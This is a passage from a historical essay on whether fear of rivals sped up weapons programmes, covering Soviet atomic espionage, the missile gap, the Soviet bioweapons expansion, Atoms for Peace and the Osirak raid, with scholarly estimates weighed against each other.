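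John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, gave the Soviets a summary of Britain's MAUD report in September 1941, at about the same time as American scientists received it. The Soviets did not act on it. German troops were approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap.

More intelligence arrived, including reports of German work, and on 28 September 1942 Stalin ordered scientists to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, credit the spies' reports with changing the Kremlin's view that such a weapon was far off. The British report, written out of fear of a German bomb, helped persuade Stalin to investigate building one.

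The Soviet project remained small in 1944, when its laboratory had about 100 people, including support staff. That September the project's leader, Igor Kurchatov, complained to Beria that the situation was completely unsatisfactory.

But Kurchatov was receiving thousands of pages from spies. In March 1943 he learned, probably from Fuchs, that British and American reactors did not need enriched uranium. Soviet physicists had thought enrichment was necessary because they had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator. Once they knew that an easier design existed, they found the lattice arrangement almost immediately. They also learned about plutonium from the same reports.

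Fuchs moved to Los Alamos in August 1944 and explained to the Soviets why plutonium was hard to use. Some of it splits spontaneously, so a simple bomb would go off too early and fizzle. The solution was implosion, in which explosives crush the plutonium very fast. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who also worked at Los Alamos, passed on further details. The first Soviet bomb followed the Nagasaki design because its builders were under pressure to finish quickly.

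As late as May 1945, Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only 400 more people for the Soviet bomb project. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's highest priority, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, most of them in mining and construction. The attack proved that a bomb would work and gave Stalin a new reason to want one. Holloway found that Stalin feared the United States would use its monopoly to dictate the post-war settlement, though he did not expect an American attack soon.

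On 12 August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project. Groves wanted it to make clear which facts scientists could discuss and which they must keep secret. The report mainly confirmed what spies had told the Soviets, but the first version mentioned by mistake that some fission products absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The Americans removed that sentence from the next version. Soviet readers compared the two line by line and realized that the missing sentence mattered.

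Ord reports a common estimate that spying saved the Soviets one to two years. The two-year figure rests mainly on their learning about plutonium in March 1943 instead of from the Smyth Report in August 1945. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute Kurchatov founded, say about a year. They have an obvious reason to stress the skill of Soviet scientists, but other evidence also suggests that a lack of knowledge was not the only thing holding the project back. In August 1945 the Soviets did not know where they would get enough uranium. Kurchatov estimated that finding 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany saved them about a year on their first reactor. Problems later closed their first plutonium-producing reactor for a year.

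Belfield goes too far in saying that the Soviets could catch up in four years only because of espionage. Holloway thinks they would have caught up without it, though more slowly. Neither estimate of the time saved by spying includes the effect of Hiroshima, which was probably larger. Without an American bomb, Stalin might have left the project in its small laboratory for years.

### How much earlier the bomb came

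The size of the acceleration depends on which decision we imagine had not been made. The table gives rough estimates. Only the first two rows draw on published estimates, and the last two are guesses.

| Decision removed | Likely delay to the first bomb | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard's letter | Little or none, perhaps a few months | British findings still reach Washington in 1941 |
| The American sprint | About a decade, according to Belfield | No peacetime government pays for a sprint, and no other country gets there first |
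| All British and American wartime work | Possibly more than a decade | Stalin, without leaked reports or Hiroshima, also waits |
| American work after the Alsos findings of November 1944 | A few years at most | The factories survive, and the Cold War revives interest |

Belfield's estimate matters most to the charge against the physicists. He asks what would have happened if the bomb had arrived in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death in 1953, when countries might have agreed more easily on international control. But a decade's delay seems too long, because the wartime project was expensive largely because it was rushed. The Americans built plants for several methods at once in case some failed. A peacetime government could have spent much less by pursuing plutonium alone, since Hanford and Los Alamos together took only about a quarter of the money, and it could have spread the cost over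 many years.

Britain also complicates the estimate. It decided in 1941 to build a bomb and tested one in 1952, drawing on what its scientists had learned in America. Without an American project, Britain would have had less knowledge but perhaps more reason to continue alone. A delay of about five years is easier to defend than one of ten, but it is still a guess about what governments would have done.

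If the bomb had come later, without a sprint, several governments might also have finished within a year or two of one another, each unsure how far the others had got. Scientists in all the major powers had seen that a bomb might be possible, and the technology was going to get cheaper. After the war, small teams built centrifuges that separated isotopes about 50 times as efficiently as the other methods. The actual dates were spread out: the United States in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

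This argument assumes that the other countries would have kept up their pace without the American example. The Soviet record suggests they might not have, since Stalin began his crash programme only after Hiroshima. The argument also assumes that a few years of American monopoly were safer than several countries getting the bomb at the same time. That is possible, but the only two nuclear attacks in history took place while only one country had the bomb.

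Belfield's hope for international control is just as uncertain. Holloway started his research sympathetic to Niels Bohr, who had hoped to prevent an arms race by telling the Soviets about the bomb before it was used. Holloway came to think that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans told him. Soviet foreign policy softened after Stalin died, but his successors or the Americans might still have rejected limits on a weapon nobody had yet built.

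Even so, the sprint was not a mistake given what the Allies knew at the time. In 1941 they knew that Germany had discovered fission, had some of the world's best physicists, and controlled both uranium mines and the Norwegian heavy-water plant. Until the summer of 1942, the two sides' reactor experiments gave similar results. Popp and colleagues conclude that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means, but that an all-out programme begun by mid-1940 would have had a slim chance of producing a few plutonium bombs in 1944. Nobody in London or Washington could have known that the chance was so small, and a Nazi monopoly would have been bad enough to justify spending heavily to guard against it.

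However, the American programme was weaker insurance against a German bomb than it looked. On that fastest schedule, Germany would have had bombs about a year before the first American test, and the American programme could only have shortened the German monopoly. It could have prevented one if the Germans had been slower.

The case for building the bomb as insurance against a German one also weakened over time. It was strong when Roosevelt approved the work in October 1941. By August 1942, Peierls and Fuchs's findings from German journals were a good reason to investigate further before spending $1.8 billion, but not to stop the work. After November 1944, little risk of a German bomb remained, and the main argument for finishing the American one was the war with Japan.

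## The missile gap and the Soviet biological weapons programme

In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of missiles able to reach the United States, but in 1961 it had four. About ten years later the United States gave up biological weapons, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme. The American missile build-up was based on a badly wrong estimate of Soviet strength. The Soviet Union may have misjudged the United States just as badly when it expanded its biological weapons programme, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

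### Where the missile gap came from

The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. An American ICBM test had failed that June. On 7 November the Gaither Report, written by a panel of outside experts for President Eisenhower, warned that the Soviets were pulling ahead. That month the American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviets would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they rushed.

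American nuclear forces consisted mostly of bombers at a limited number of bases. The agencies thought that 100 missiles could destroy almost all of these bases, leaving the United States unable to strike back.

In a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint for the CIA in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the figure of 500 to an earlier mistake. Air Force analysts had predicted that the Soviets would have about 500 long-range bombers. They started from the floor space of a Moscow factory, guessed that it ran two shifts and that a second factory would follow, and assumed that the Soviets wanted to destroy a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers.

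CIA economists then studied the tail numbers in photographs of the planes. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. The Soviets eventually built only 93 bombers of this type, while the American fleet grew to more than 2,500. After Sputnik, the agencies dropped the bomber forecast, and the Air Force analysts reused its number for ICBMs.

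The new forecast soon came into question as well. By the summer of 1958 the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the American Atlas missile, told the CIA's director that there had been many more and that the director's staff were misleading him. A committee investigated and found no evidence of this. Lanphier still thought six tests were too few to fit the forecast, because in his company's experience a missile needed at least twenty before it was ready. The two figures did conflict, but the error was in the forecast.

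The agencies increasingly disagreed with one another. A CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), lists what each had predicted a year earlier:

| | Soviet ICBMs on launchers, mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

The Air Force wanted several thousand ICBMs and needed a large Soviet force to justify them. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, were closest to the truth, but few people at the CIA took their numbers seriously, partly because their motive was so obvious. British analysts also made more accurate estimates from much the same raw intelligence, so the Americans' assumptions must have caused much of the error.

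Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When American reconnaissance planes failed to find the missiles, intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, said the Soviets were hiding them in barns and medieval monasteries.

Eisenhower was more sceptical. He had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the missing bombers, and learned how much of that forecast had been guesswork. But his evidence came partly from secret U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union, which he could not mention to his critics in Congress. In a talking paper, *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), the CIA concluded that the intelligence estimates had contributed to the crisis but had not caused it. The CIA had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the leaks, the election campaign and Khrushchev's boasts certainly contributed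 too.

### Ellsberg at RAND

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War, spent the summer of 1958 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. He returned the next year as a permanent employee. As a schoolboy he had written an essay against nuclear weapons. Belfield quotes at length from his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, in *Are you really in a race?*

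That first summer Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks reading secret studies. He wrote that his colleagues felt they were "in the most literal sense working to save the world". He and another young analyst stayed out of RAND's generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect it. When a former adviser at Harvard accused him of selling out for a high salary, he replied that he would gladly do the work for nothing.

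RAND's analysts made a more careful argument than the politicians who compared numbers of missiles. Albert Wohlstetter, one of the most influential, argued in 1959 that what mattered was how much of the American force would survive a surprise attack. To be cautious, they often assumed that the Soviets would attack with only 150 or 250 missiles, well below the 500 in the forecast. But the CIA stopped sending its estimates to outside contractors after 1958, so RAND saw only the Air Force's figures. According to Kaplan, almost nobody at RAND knew that other agencies expected far fewer missiles, in some cases only 50.

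Ellsberg published his memoir decades later, after many years of campaigning against nuclear weapons, so he may exaggerate how completely RAND was taken in. Kaplan's account, which draws on interviews and government papers, supports him on the main point.

### Four missiles against forty

In August 1960 the first successful American spy satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. John F. Kennedy, then running for president, had heard in July that the agencies disagreed about the missile gap, according to Military Wiki, but he made it a campaign issue anyway. In January 1961 his new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, who had strongly believed in the gap, went through the satellite photographs themselves. They found no launchers for the Soviet missile, although the launchers were large and easy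 to spot.

The official estimate fell only in September, from between 140 and 200 operational missiles to between 10 and 25 (Weapons and Warfare, a military history website). Even that was too high. The Soviets had put four ICBMs at a base at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, and the United States had about forty. Ellsberg remembered the estimate itself as "exactly four", and Belfield dates that figure to June, when the official estimate was still pessimistic.

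Ellsberg concluded from the finding that the Soviets had passed up their only chance to threaten a disarming first strike, since they could have built many missiles in the three or four years after their first test but had not. This is plausible, but they may instead have been waiting for a better missile. Their first ICBM was a bad weapon that needed an enormous launch site, and Weapons and Warfare reports that Khrushchev later called it "only a symbolic counterthreat".

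The American build-up continued after the gap had disappeared. In March 1961, before the new estimate, Kennedy's plans called for about 600 Minuteman missiles (a new ICBM in protected underground silos) and 29 Polaris submarines with 16 missiles each, or about 1,060 missiles in total. The United States eventually built 1,000 Minutemen and 41 submarines, which raised the total to 1,656.

The build-up continued partly because the government had started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once after Sputnik, which gave many officers, companies and members of Congress a stake in them. Kennedy had also promised to close the gap. By a well-known account, McNamara said that about 950 Minutemen was the smallest number he could take to Congress without being "murdered", and the Air Force wanted far more.

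Wohlstetter's argument also held under the new estimate, because bombers would still be vulnerable to a future Soviet force. That was a good reason to build submarines and underground silos, but it did much less to justify building so many. The Soviets were developing better missiles. An estimate that the US State Department has since published put their force at 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964. But in March 1963 American analysts found no sign that the Soviets were trying to match the United States in intercontinental weapons (*National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63*).

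Belfield suggests that the false alarm brought forward the development and stockpiling of ICBMs by around five years. That estimate is too high for development, because the Americans were already testing an ICBM in June 1957, before Sputnik and the Gaither Report, and had a successful test by November 1958. It is more plausible for stockpiling, since a president who knew in 1958 that the Soviets had four missiles would have had trouble justifying hundreds of American ones so soon.

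In late 1957 a rapid missile buildup was a reasonable precaution. The Soviets had tested an ICBM first, their country was closed to outsiders, and a successful surprise attack would have been catastrophic. The case was much weaker by April 1960, when a group of analysts from several agencies reported that the only operational Soviet ICBM site was the test range. Better intelligence cost much less than missiles, but Eisenhower stopped U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because he hoped for an arms agreement and did not want to provoke the Soviets.

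### The Gilpatric speech and Cuba

In a speech on 21 October 1961 that Ellsberg had helped to shape, Gilpatric made it clear that the United States was ahead and knew it. A year later the Americans discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy afterwards put the odds of the crisis ending in war at "between 1/3 and even".

Ellsberg came to think the speech had helped cause the crisis. Gilpatric spoke during a Soviet Communist Party congress, four days after Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, so the speech looked like a deliberate humiliation in reply to a concession. Belfield adds that the Soviets immediately responded with two nuclear tests, including the largest in history, though Khrushchev had announced the largest test at the opening of the congress, before Gilpatric spoke.

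Historians disagree about how much American superiority influenced Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argue that American displays of superiority, including the speech, helped push him into it. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked in Soviet archives, give more weight to his fear of losing Cuba. The United States had backed a failed invasion there in April 1961, and he had good reason to expect another. In his memoirs, Khrushchev said that his main aim was to protect Cuba, but that the missiles would also have evened the balance of power.

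The second motive helps explain Khrushchev's choice of weapon. Soviet troops alone might have deterred an invasion, but medium-range missiles in Cuba could also reach American cities, which made them a quick substitute for the ICBMs he lacked. American superiority therefore probably contributed to his decision. The speech is a weaker explanation, because he already knew how few missiles he had and learned from Gilpatric only that his bluff had failed.

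The speech also had a purpose. Bird and Bird note that the new estimate exposed Khrushchev's bluff just as the Berlin crisis was nearing its peak, and letting him believe that the bluff still worked might also have been dangerous. American superiority did not depend on the missile gap either, since even a much slower American programme, together with the bombers, would have left the Soviets far behind in 1962.

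### Nixon's renunciation and the Soviet expansion

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. It destroyed its stocks over the next few years, with journalists watching, and converted its laboratories and factories to other uses. Britain, which had already given up its own programme, had proposed a treaty that July. The Soviets opposed the idea until 1971, when they and the Americans negotiated a final text that dropped the proposed ban on research and provisions for inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

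As these negotiations were finishing, the Soviet leadership secretly approved a huge, secret expansion of its biological weapons programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) dates the decision to the very end of 1971. The Soviets had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but now wanted to use the new techniques of genetic engineering.

The Soviet biological weapons programme became the largest in the world, with 40 or 50 research, development and production sites, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the plants were ready to begin mass production if a major war seemed likely. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, instead counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked under civilian cover.

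Few people knew the programme's full purpose. At one institute with a staff of 4,200, only 30 were cleared to know it, according to slides from a talk by Leitenberg (CISSM, 2013). The West learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989 and another in 1992. Documents from the National Security Archive show that the foreign and defence ministers were among those who discussed hiding it while Gorbachev was promoting openness.

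### Whether the Soviets thought the Americans were cheating

Belfield lists the Soviet expansion as a possible mistaken race, in which the Soviets assumed that the Americans would break the convention and decided to do the same. Some evidence supports this. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories and complained that the visit was superficial. In 1977 two retired Soviet generals wrote in an American magazine that the United States had been working on "genetic weapons" for a long time. The former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed for their 2012 history of the programme all remembered briefings from the secret police about American work on biological weapons.

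But this mostly shows what officials told other people. The briefers never gave the scientists any evidence, and some scientists saw the briefings as a crude appeal to patriotism. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the Americans had really ended their programme, although they may not have passed this on. They had a history of giving the military exaggerated figures about American forces, which helped generals get money for the weapons they wanted.

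Some military planners may still have believed the story that the Americans had closed their government laboratories but moved the work to universities and private companies. It would have seemed plausible because the Soviets were hiding their own programme behind civilian institutes, and without inspections nobody could disprove it. But Soviet intelligence never located an American programme between 1971 and 1992, so real fear of one should have faded at least somewhat over those twenty years, yet the Soviet programme kept going.

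### The American deception operation

American intelligence agencies gave the Soviets another reason for suspicion. From about 1965, the FBI and the Army fed them false information about American chemical and biological weapons research to mislead Soviet scientists. The operation continued after Nixon's announcement, and a double agent told the Soviets that the United States was secretly keeping an offensive biological programme. The rest of the government did not know. The CIA and the National Security Council found out in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year.

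Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, raises the possibility that American intelligence was "a little too clever" when it passed false reports to the Soviet Union through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working for the Americans. Garthoff connects these reports with a Soviet decision in January 1973 to step up work on biological weapons. If the reports did influence that decision, the United States would have alarmed its rival and undone the effect of its own disarmament.

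Leitenberg calls the operation "incomprehensibly foolish" but concludes that it did not affect the Soviet decision. Neither the Central Committee documents he has seen nor any account of the 1971 proposal for the expansion mentions it, and nobody he interviewed had heard of it.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The documents date from 1986 to 1992, at least fourteen years after the decision. The accounts of the proposal are second-hand, and the scientists interviewed lacked the clearance to know how the leadership reached its decision. Reports from a double agent might have reached only a few people, and the records from the time are still secret.

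However, the case that the operation had an effect rests almost entirely on timing. It ended about six months before the decision that Leitenberg describes and a year and a half before the January 1973 decision. The false reports may have helped people who already wanted a bigger programme, but there is no good evidence that they changed anyone's mind.

### Soviet motives at home

The evidence for domestic motives is stronger. In the late 1960s Soviet biology was far behind the West. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious chemist in the Academy of Sciences and one of the Politburo's scientific advisers, wanted money for molecular genetics. He reportedly said that nobody in the party leadership would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is genuine, but nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed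 considered Ovchinnikov the most important person in winning support for the new programme.

General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing biological programme, faced some officials in the Ministry of Defence who thought his weapons were ineffective and unnecessary now that the Soviet Union had so many nuclear ones. Nixon's decision to abandon biological weapons may have strengthened their case, because the Americans had given the weapons' lack of military usefulness as a reason. Smirnov therefore had a strong interest in persuading his colleagues that the Americans were lying.

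Soviet leaders might also have expanded their programme because they believed Nixon's renunciation. If the Americans had really stopped, a secret programme would give the Soviet Union a weapon that its main rival lacked and was not preparing to defend against. The CISSM slides list this opportunity among the possible motives. If this was a motive, the renunciation did encourage the expansion, but for the opposite reason to the one Belfield gives.

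Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision, including the existing programme, the military's habit of copying new Western technology, and the good chance of keeping the work secret. He mentions American cheating only as a claim scientists made to get money. His account comes largely from people on the civilian side, who saw the academy's lobbying more clearly than the generals' plans, so it may overstate Ovchinnikov's importance. Even so, the Soviets would probably have expanded the programme without the deception, and perhaps without Nixon's announcement. They had been working on biological weapons for more than forty years, and genetic engineering was an obvious next step.

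### Two mistakes about a rival

The United States built up its missiles as a precaution against a Soviet lead that did not exist. It did give up its biological weapons, but many people in the Soviet programme did not believe this, and those who did may have seen an opportunity. The missile gap is the clearer case of acceleration, because the Americans feared a nuclear attack and, in preparing for one, probably filled their arsenal sooner than they otherwise would have. The Soviet programme is hard to call a precaution without knowing whether the people who approved it were afraid.

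The mistake about missiles was also easier to correct, because satellites could photograph launchers. They could not show what was happening inside a university laboratory, and the negotiators had removed inspections from the convention. But better information might not have been enough. The Americans learned the truth about the missile gap in 1961 and kept building missiles, much as they had finished the atomic bomb after learning that Germany did not have one.

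## Atoms for Peace and the bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor

Governments have also tried to keep more countries from getting the bomb, and two of these efforts may have brought countries closer to getting it. In 1953 the United States offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that promised not to use it for weapons. In 1981 Israel bombed a reactor that France had sold to Iraq on similar terms. Critics say that countries learned how to make bombs through the American program, and that the Israeli raid gave Iraq a reason to make one. Many countries have received civilian help, and a smaller number have had their nuclear sites attacked, so scholars can test these claims with data as well as individual cases.

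### Eisenhower's bargain

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations that the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons would eventually spread to other countries, perhaps to all of them. He proposed an international agency to which the nuclear powers would give uranium from their stockpiles for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation.

Under Atoms for Peace, as the plan became known, the United States and other suppliers sold or gave research reactors, fuel and training directly to other countries, which promised to use them peacefully and usually accepted inspections. The agency opened in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and became the inspector, but never much of a uranium bank. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let the IAEA check, and in return kept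 the right to civilian technology.

Stopping the spread of the bomb was only one of Eisenhower's aims. He also wanted to impress neutral countries and reduce the uranium available for Soviet weapons.

A country that wants a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are usually harder to get than a workable design. A civilian nuclear programme can help it get either material. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, while fuel for a typical power station contains about 19. A plant that enriches uranium for such fuel has already removed most of the uranium-238, and the same machines can remove the rest.

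Plutonium that forms in a reactor stays inside intensely radioactive fuel until someone dissolves the fuel and separates out the plutonium, a process called reprocessing. Scientists who learn to do this for civilian purposes can also do it for a bomb.

### India's test

Canada supplied India with a 40-megawatt research reactor that started up in 1960, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors checked. At full power, the reactor could make enough plutonium for a Nagasaki-type bomb in about 200 days. India built its own reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium. On 18 May 1974 it set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion.

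India's next large research reactor, designed by its own engineers, did not start up until 1985, which suggests that the Canadian reactor brought the test forward by up to a decade. The figure could be smaller, because without the Canadian plutonium India would have been in more of a hurry, especially after China tested a bomb in 1964. But the engineers who designed India's own reactor had learned much from the Canadian one, and might have taken longer without it.

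The test also made suppliers more careful. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries agreed on common rules for what they would sell and which inspections they would demand.

### Whether civilian help spreads weapons

To find out whether India was typical, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann compiled more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one country helped another with civilian nuclear technology. He describes the data in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), a study of why countries provide such help. He then compared countries year by year to see whether those that had received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme, after allowing for other influences such as wealth and conflict with other states.

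Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that civilian nuclear assistance made a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. This was true even of less sensitive help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. He argues that assistance makes a bomb cheaper and gives leaders more confidence that they can build one, which matters most when they feel threatened. He developed the argument with case histories in a 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*. He concludes that no civilian assistance is "proliferation-proof."

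His critics answered in an exchange of letters, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues' *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010). Any study of this kind has difficulty establishing cause, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign agreements for reactors and training. The agreements may therefore result from its ambitions rather than create them. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but not remove it, since governments hide such ambitions.

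Miller (2017), however, found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2000. More than 15 countries have sought the bomb since the first power reactor started up in the 1950s, but only Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan did so after beginning an energy programme, according to *Nuclear energy programs do not increase likelihood of proliferation, study finds* (2017).

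Miller accepts that an energy programme makes a country more able to build a bomb, but thinks other effects offset this. Inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies watch such a country more closely. It also has more to lose from sanctions, because it needs foreign fuel and parts. In the mid-1970s, for instance, the United States helped persuade South Korea to drop its weapons plans by threatening to withhold support for its power reactors. Miller adds in a Belfer Center seminar summary, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, that a country with civilian technology can keep the option of a bomb open without building one.

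CleanTechnica's *Self-Styled "Pro-Nuclear Environmentalists" In Denial About Connections Between Nuclear Power & Weapons* objects to how supporters of nuclear power use Miller's study. In the raw figures, the yearly chance of starting a weapons programme was more than twice as high in countries that had a power reactor or were building one. This difference fits Miller's conclusion only if it could be due to chance, or if it shrinks after allowing for other features of those countries. With so few weapons programmes to study, even a real doubling of the risk could easily look like chance.

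Fuhrmann and Miller disagree less than their titles suggest. As an invented example, suppose a country has a 0.2 percent chance each year of starting a weapons programme, and civilian nuclear technology doubles that chance. Over 25 years, the country's chance of starting a programme would be about 5 percent without the technology and a little under 10 percent with it. The technology would roughly double the risk, yet more than nine in ten countries that had it would not start a weapons programme in that time.

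Fuhrmann counts all civilian nuclear help, including training and research reactors, while Miller counts programmes to generate electricity. India took its plutonium from a research reactor, and Israel bombed one in Iraq. Research reactors are cheaper than power stations, give a country less to lose from sanctions, and can be better suited to making plutonium for weapons, so they may be more dangerous.

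Neither approach fits Pakistan very well, because Pakistan got its most important civilian technology, centrifuge designs, by theft. A. Q. Khan, who led the country's enrichment programme, took the designs from the Netherlands, where he had worked in the 1970s for a contractor to a European company that enriched fuel for power stations.

Without Atoms for Peace, civilian technology would still have spread. Britain, Canada, France and the Soviet Union all had reactors to export, and more of their sales might have gone without international inspection, like Canada's to India. The former RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter still thought the rules were much too loose. He argued in "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules", included in a collection by Sokolski, Gilinsky and colleagues, that a country could come very close to a weapon while keeping its promises. Atoms for Peace probably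 helped India get the bomb sooner, but whether the program increased the number of countries with nuclear weapons is still uncertain, because it also created the inspections that have held others back.

### The raid on Osirak

In the mid-1970s France agreed to sell Iraq a 40-megawatt research reactor, usually known as Osirak, for a site near Baghdad. France had refused Iraq's first request, for a type better suited to making plutonium. Iraq belonged to the NPT, so the IAEA would inspect the reactor, but the Israeli government did not trust these arrangements. As HuffPost's *The Bombing of Osirak* recounts, diplomacy, sabotage and assassination failed to stop construction, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin decided to use force. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it had run.

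Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the raid was a successful preventive strike. Many people had long regarded it as the model of one because Iraq still had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991. Reiter's doubts rest partly on the reactor's design, which was poorly suited to making plutonium. It ran on uranium enriched to 93 percent, which contains little of the uranium-238 that turns into plutonium. Iraq would have had to put natural uranium around the core, irradiate it and remove it without anyone noticing. French technicians would have been working at the site, in addition to the visiting inspectors, according to an op-ed reposted in Hot Air's *The Osirak attack backfired and so will an attack on Iran* (2012). Drawing on Reiter, the op-ed estimates that making enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken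 several years, perhaps until well into the 1990s.

The fuel was itself a danger. France had delivered about 12 kilograms of it by the time of the raid, roughly half of what the IAEA assumes a country needs for a first weapon. Iraq kept the fuel after the bombing, and in 1990, after invading Kuwait, it began a crash programme to turn its French and Soviet reactor fuel into a bomb. The 1991 war cut the programme short.

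Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid triggered a secret nuclear weapons programme that had not existed before. Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention a few months later and put him to work on enriching uranium. The Iraqis spent much of their effort on giant electromagnets, a method the Americans had used at Oak Ridge and abandoned soon after the Second World War. It was slow and inefficient, but Iraq could build most of the equipment without attracting attention. By 1991, Braut-Hegghammer finds, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make a nuclear weapon.

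The best-known figures for the programme's growth come from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later moved to the United States:

| | Before the raid | After the raid |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists and technical staff | 400 | 7,000 |
| Investment | $400 million | $10 billion |

Hamza gave these numbers from memory on CNN in February 2003, and they may be unreliable. He was then making the case for invading Iraq, and inspectors later found that he had been badly wrong about how close Iraq still was to a bomb. His numbers also compare the cost of an imported reactor and laboratories with that of an entire secret industry over about ten years. Still, inspectors who reached Iraq after the 1991 war found very large enrichment plants that foreign intelligence agencies had missed, so the programme had clearly grown a great deal.

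The raid may nevertheless have delayed an Iraqi bomb. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that it forced Iraq onto a harder, slower route to a bomb, and after ten years of work Iraq still did not have one. A working reactor would also have given Saddam a second source of fissile material, and he could have expelled the inspectors at any time.

The raid's effect depends on what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor. Iraq had been at war with Iran since September 1980, which gave him a strong reason to want a nuclear weapon whatever Israel did. If he would have started a secret enrichment programme within a year or two anyway, the raid usefully removed a second route to the bomb. But the raid created the programme it was meant to prevent if he would otherwise have kept the reactor under inspection for most of the 1980s. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence that no weapons programme existed before June 1981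 makes this second possibility somewhat more likely. Even so, the raid did not clearly bring an Iraqi bomb closer, since the reactor might have produced one at about the same time as the enrichment programme.

After 1981 Israel had less warning, because inspectors had known where the reactor was but nobody outside Iraq knew about the enrichment plants. Saddam's invasion of Kuwait and the war that followed finally stopped the programme, but Israel could not have counted on either.

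### Other attacks on nuclear programmes

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear programmes since 1941, many of them on sites that the IAEA was inspecting. The earliest were the Allied raids on the heavy-water plant in Norway.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Countries attacked when they believed the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways, and fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to hold them back. This choice of targets makes the effects of attacks hard to judge, because the governments attacked are often the ones most determined to get a bomb. If such a government tries harder afterwards, the attack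 may not be the reason.

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, asked whether bombing nuclear facilities affects proliferation. The individual cases point in different directions:

- Israel destroyed a secret Syrian reactor in 2007. Syria is not known to have rebuilt it, though civil war broke out four years later.
- Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr between 1984 and 1988. In 1987 Iran secretly bought centrifuge designs from Khan's network, but a long war in which Iraq used chemical weapons was reason enough.
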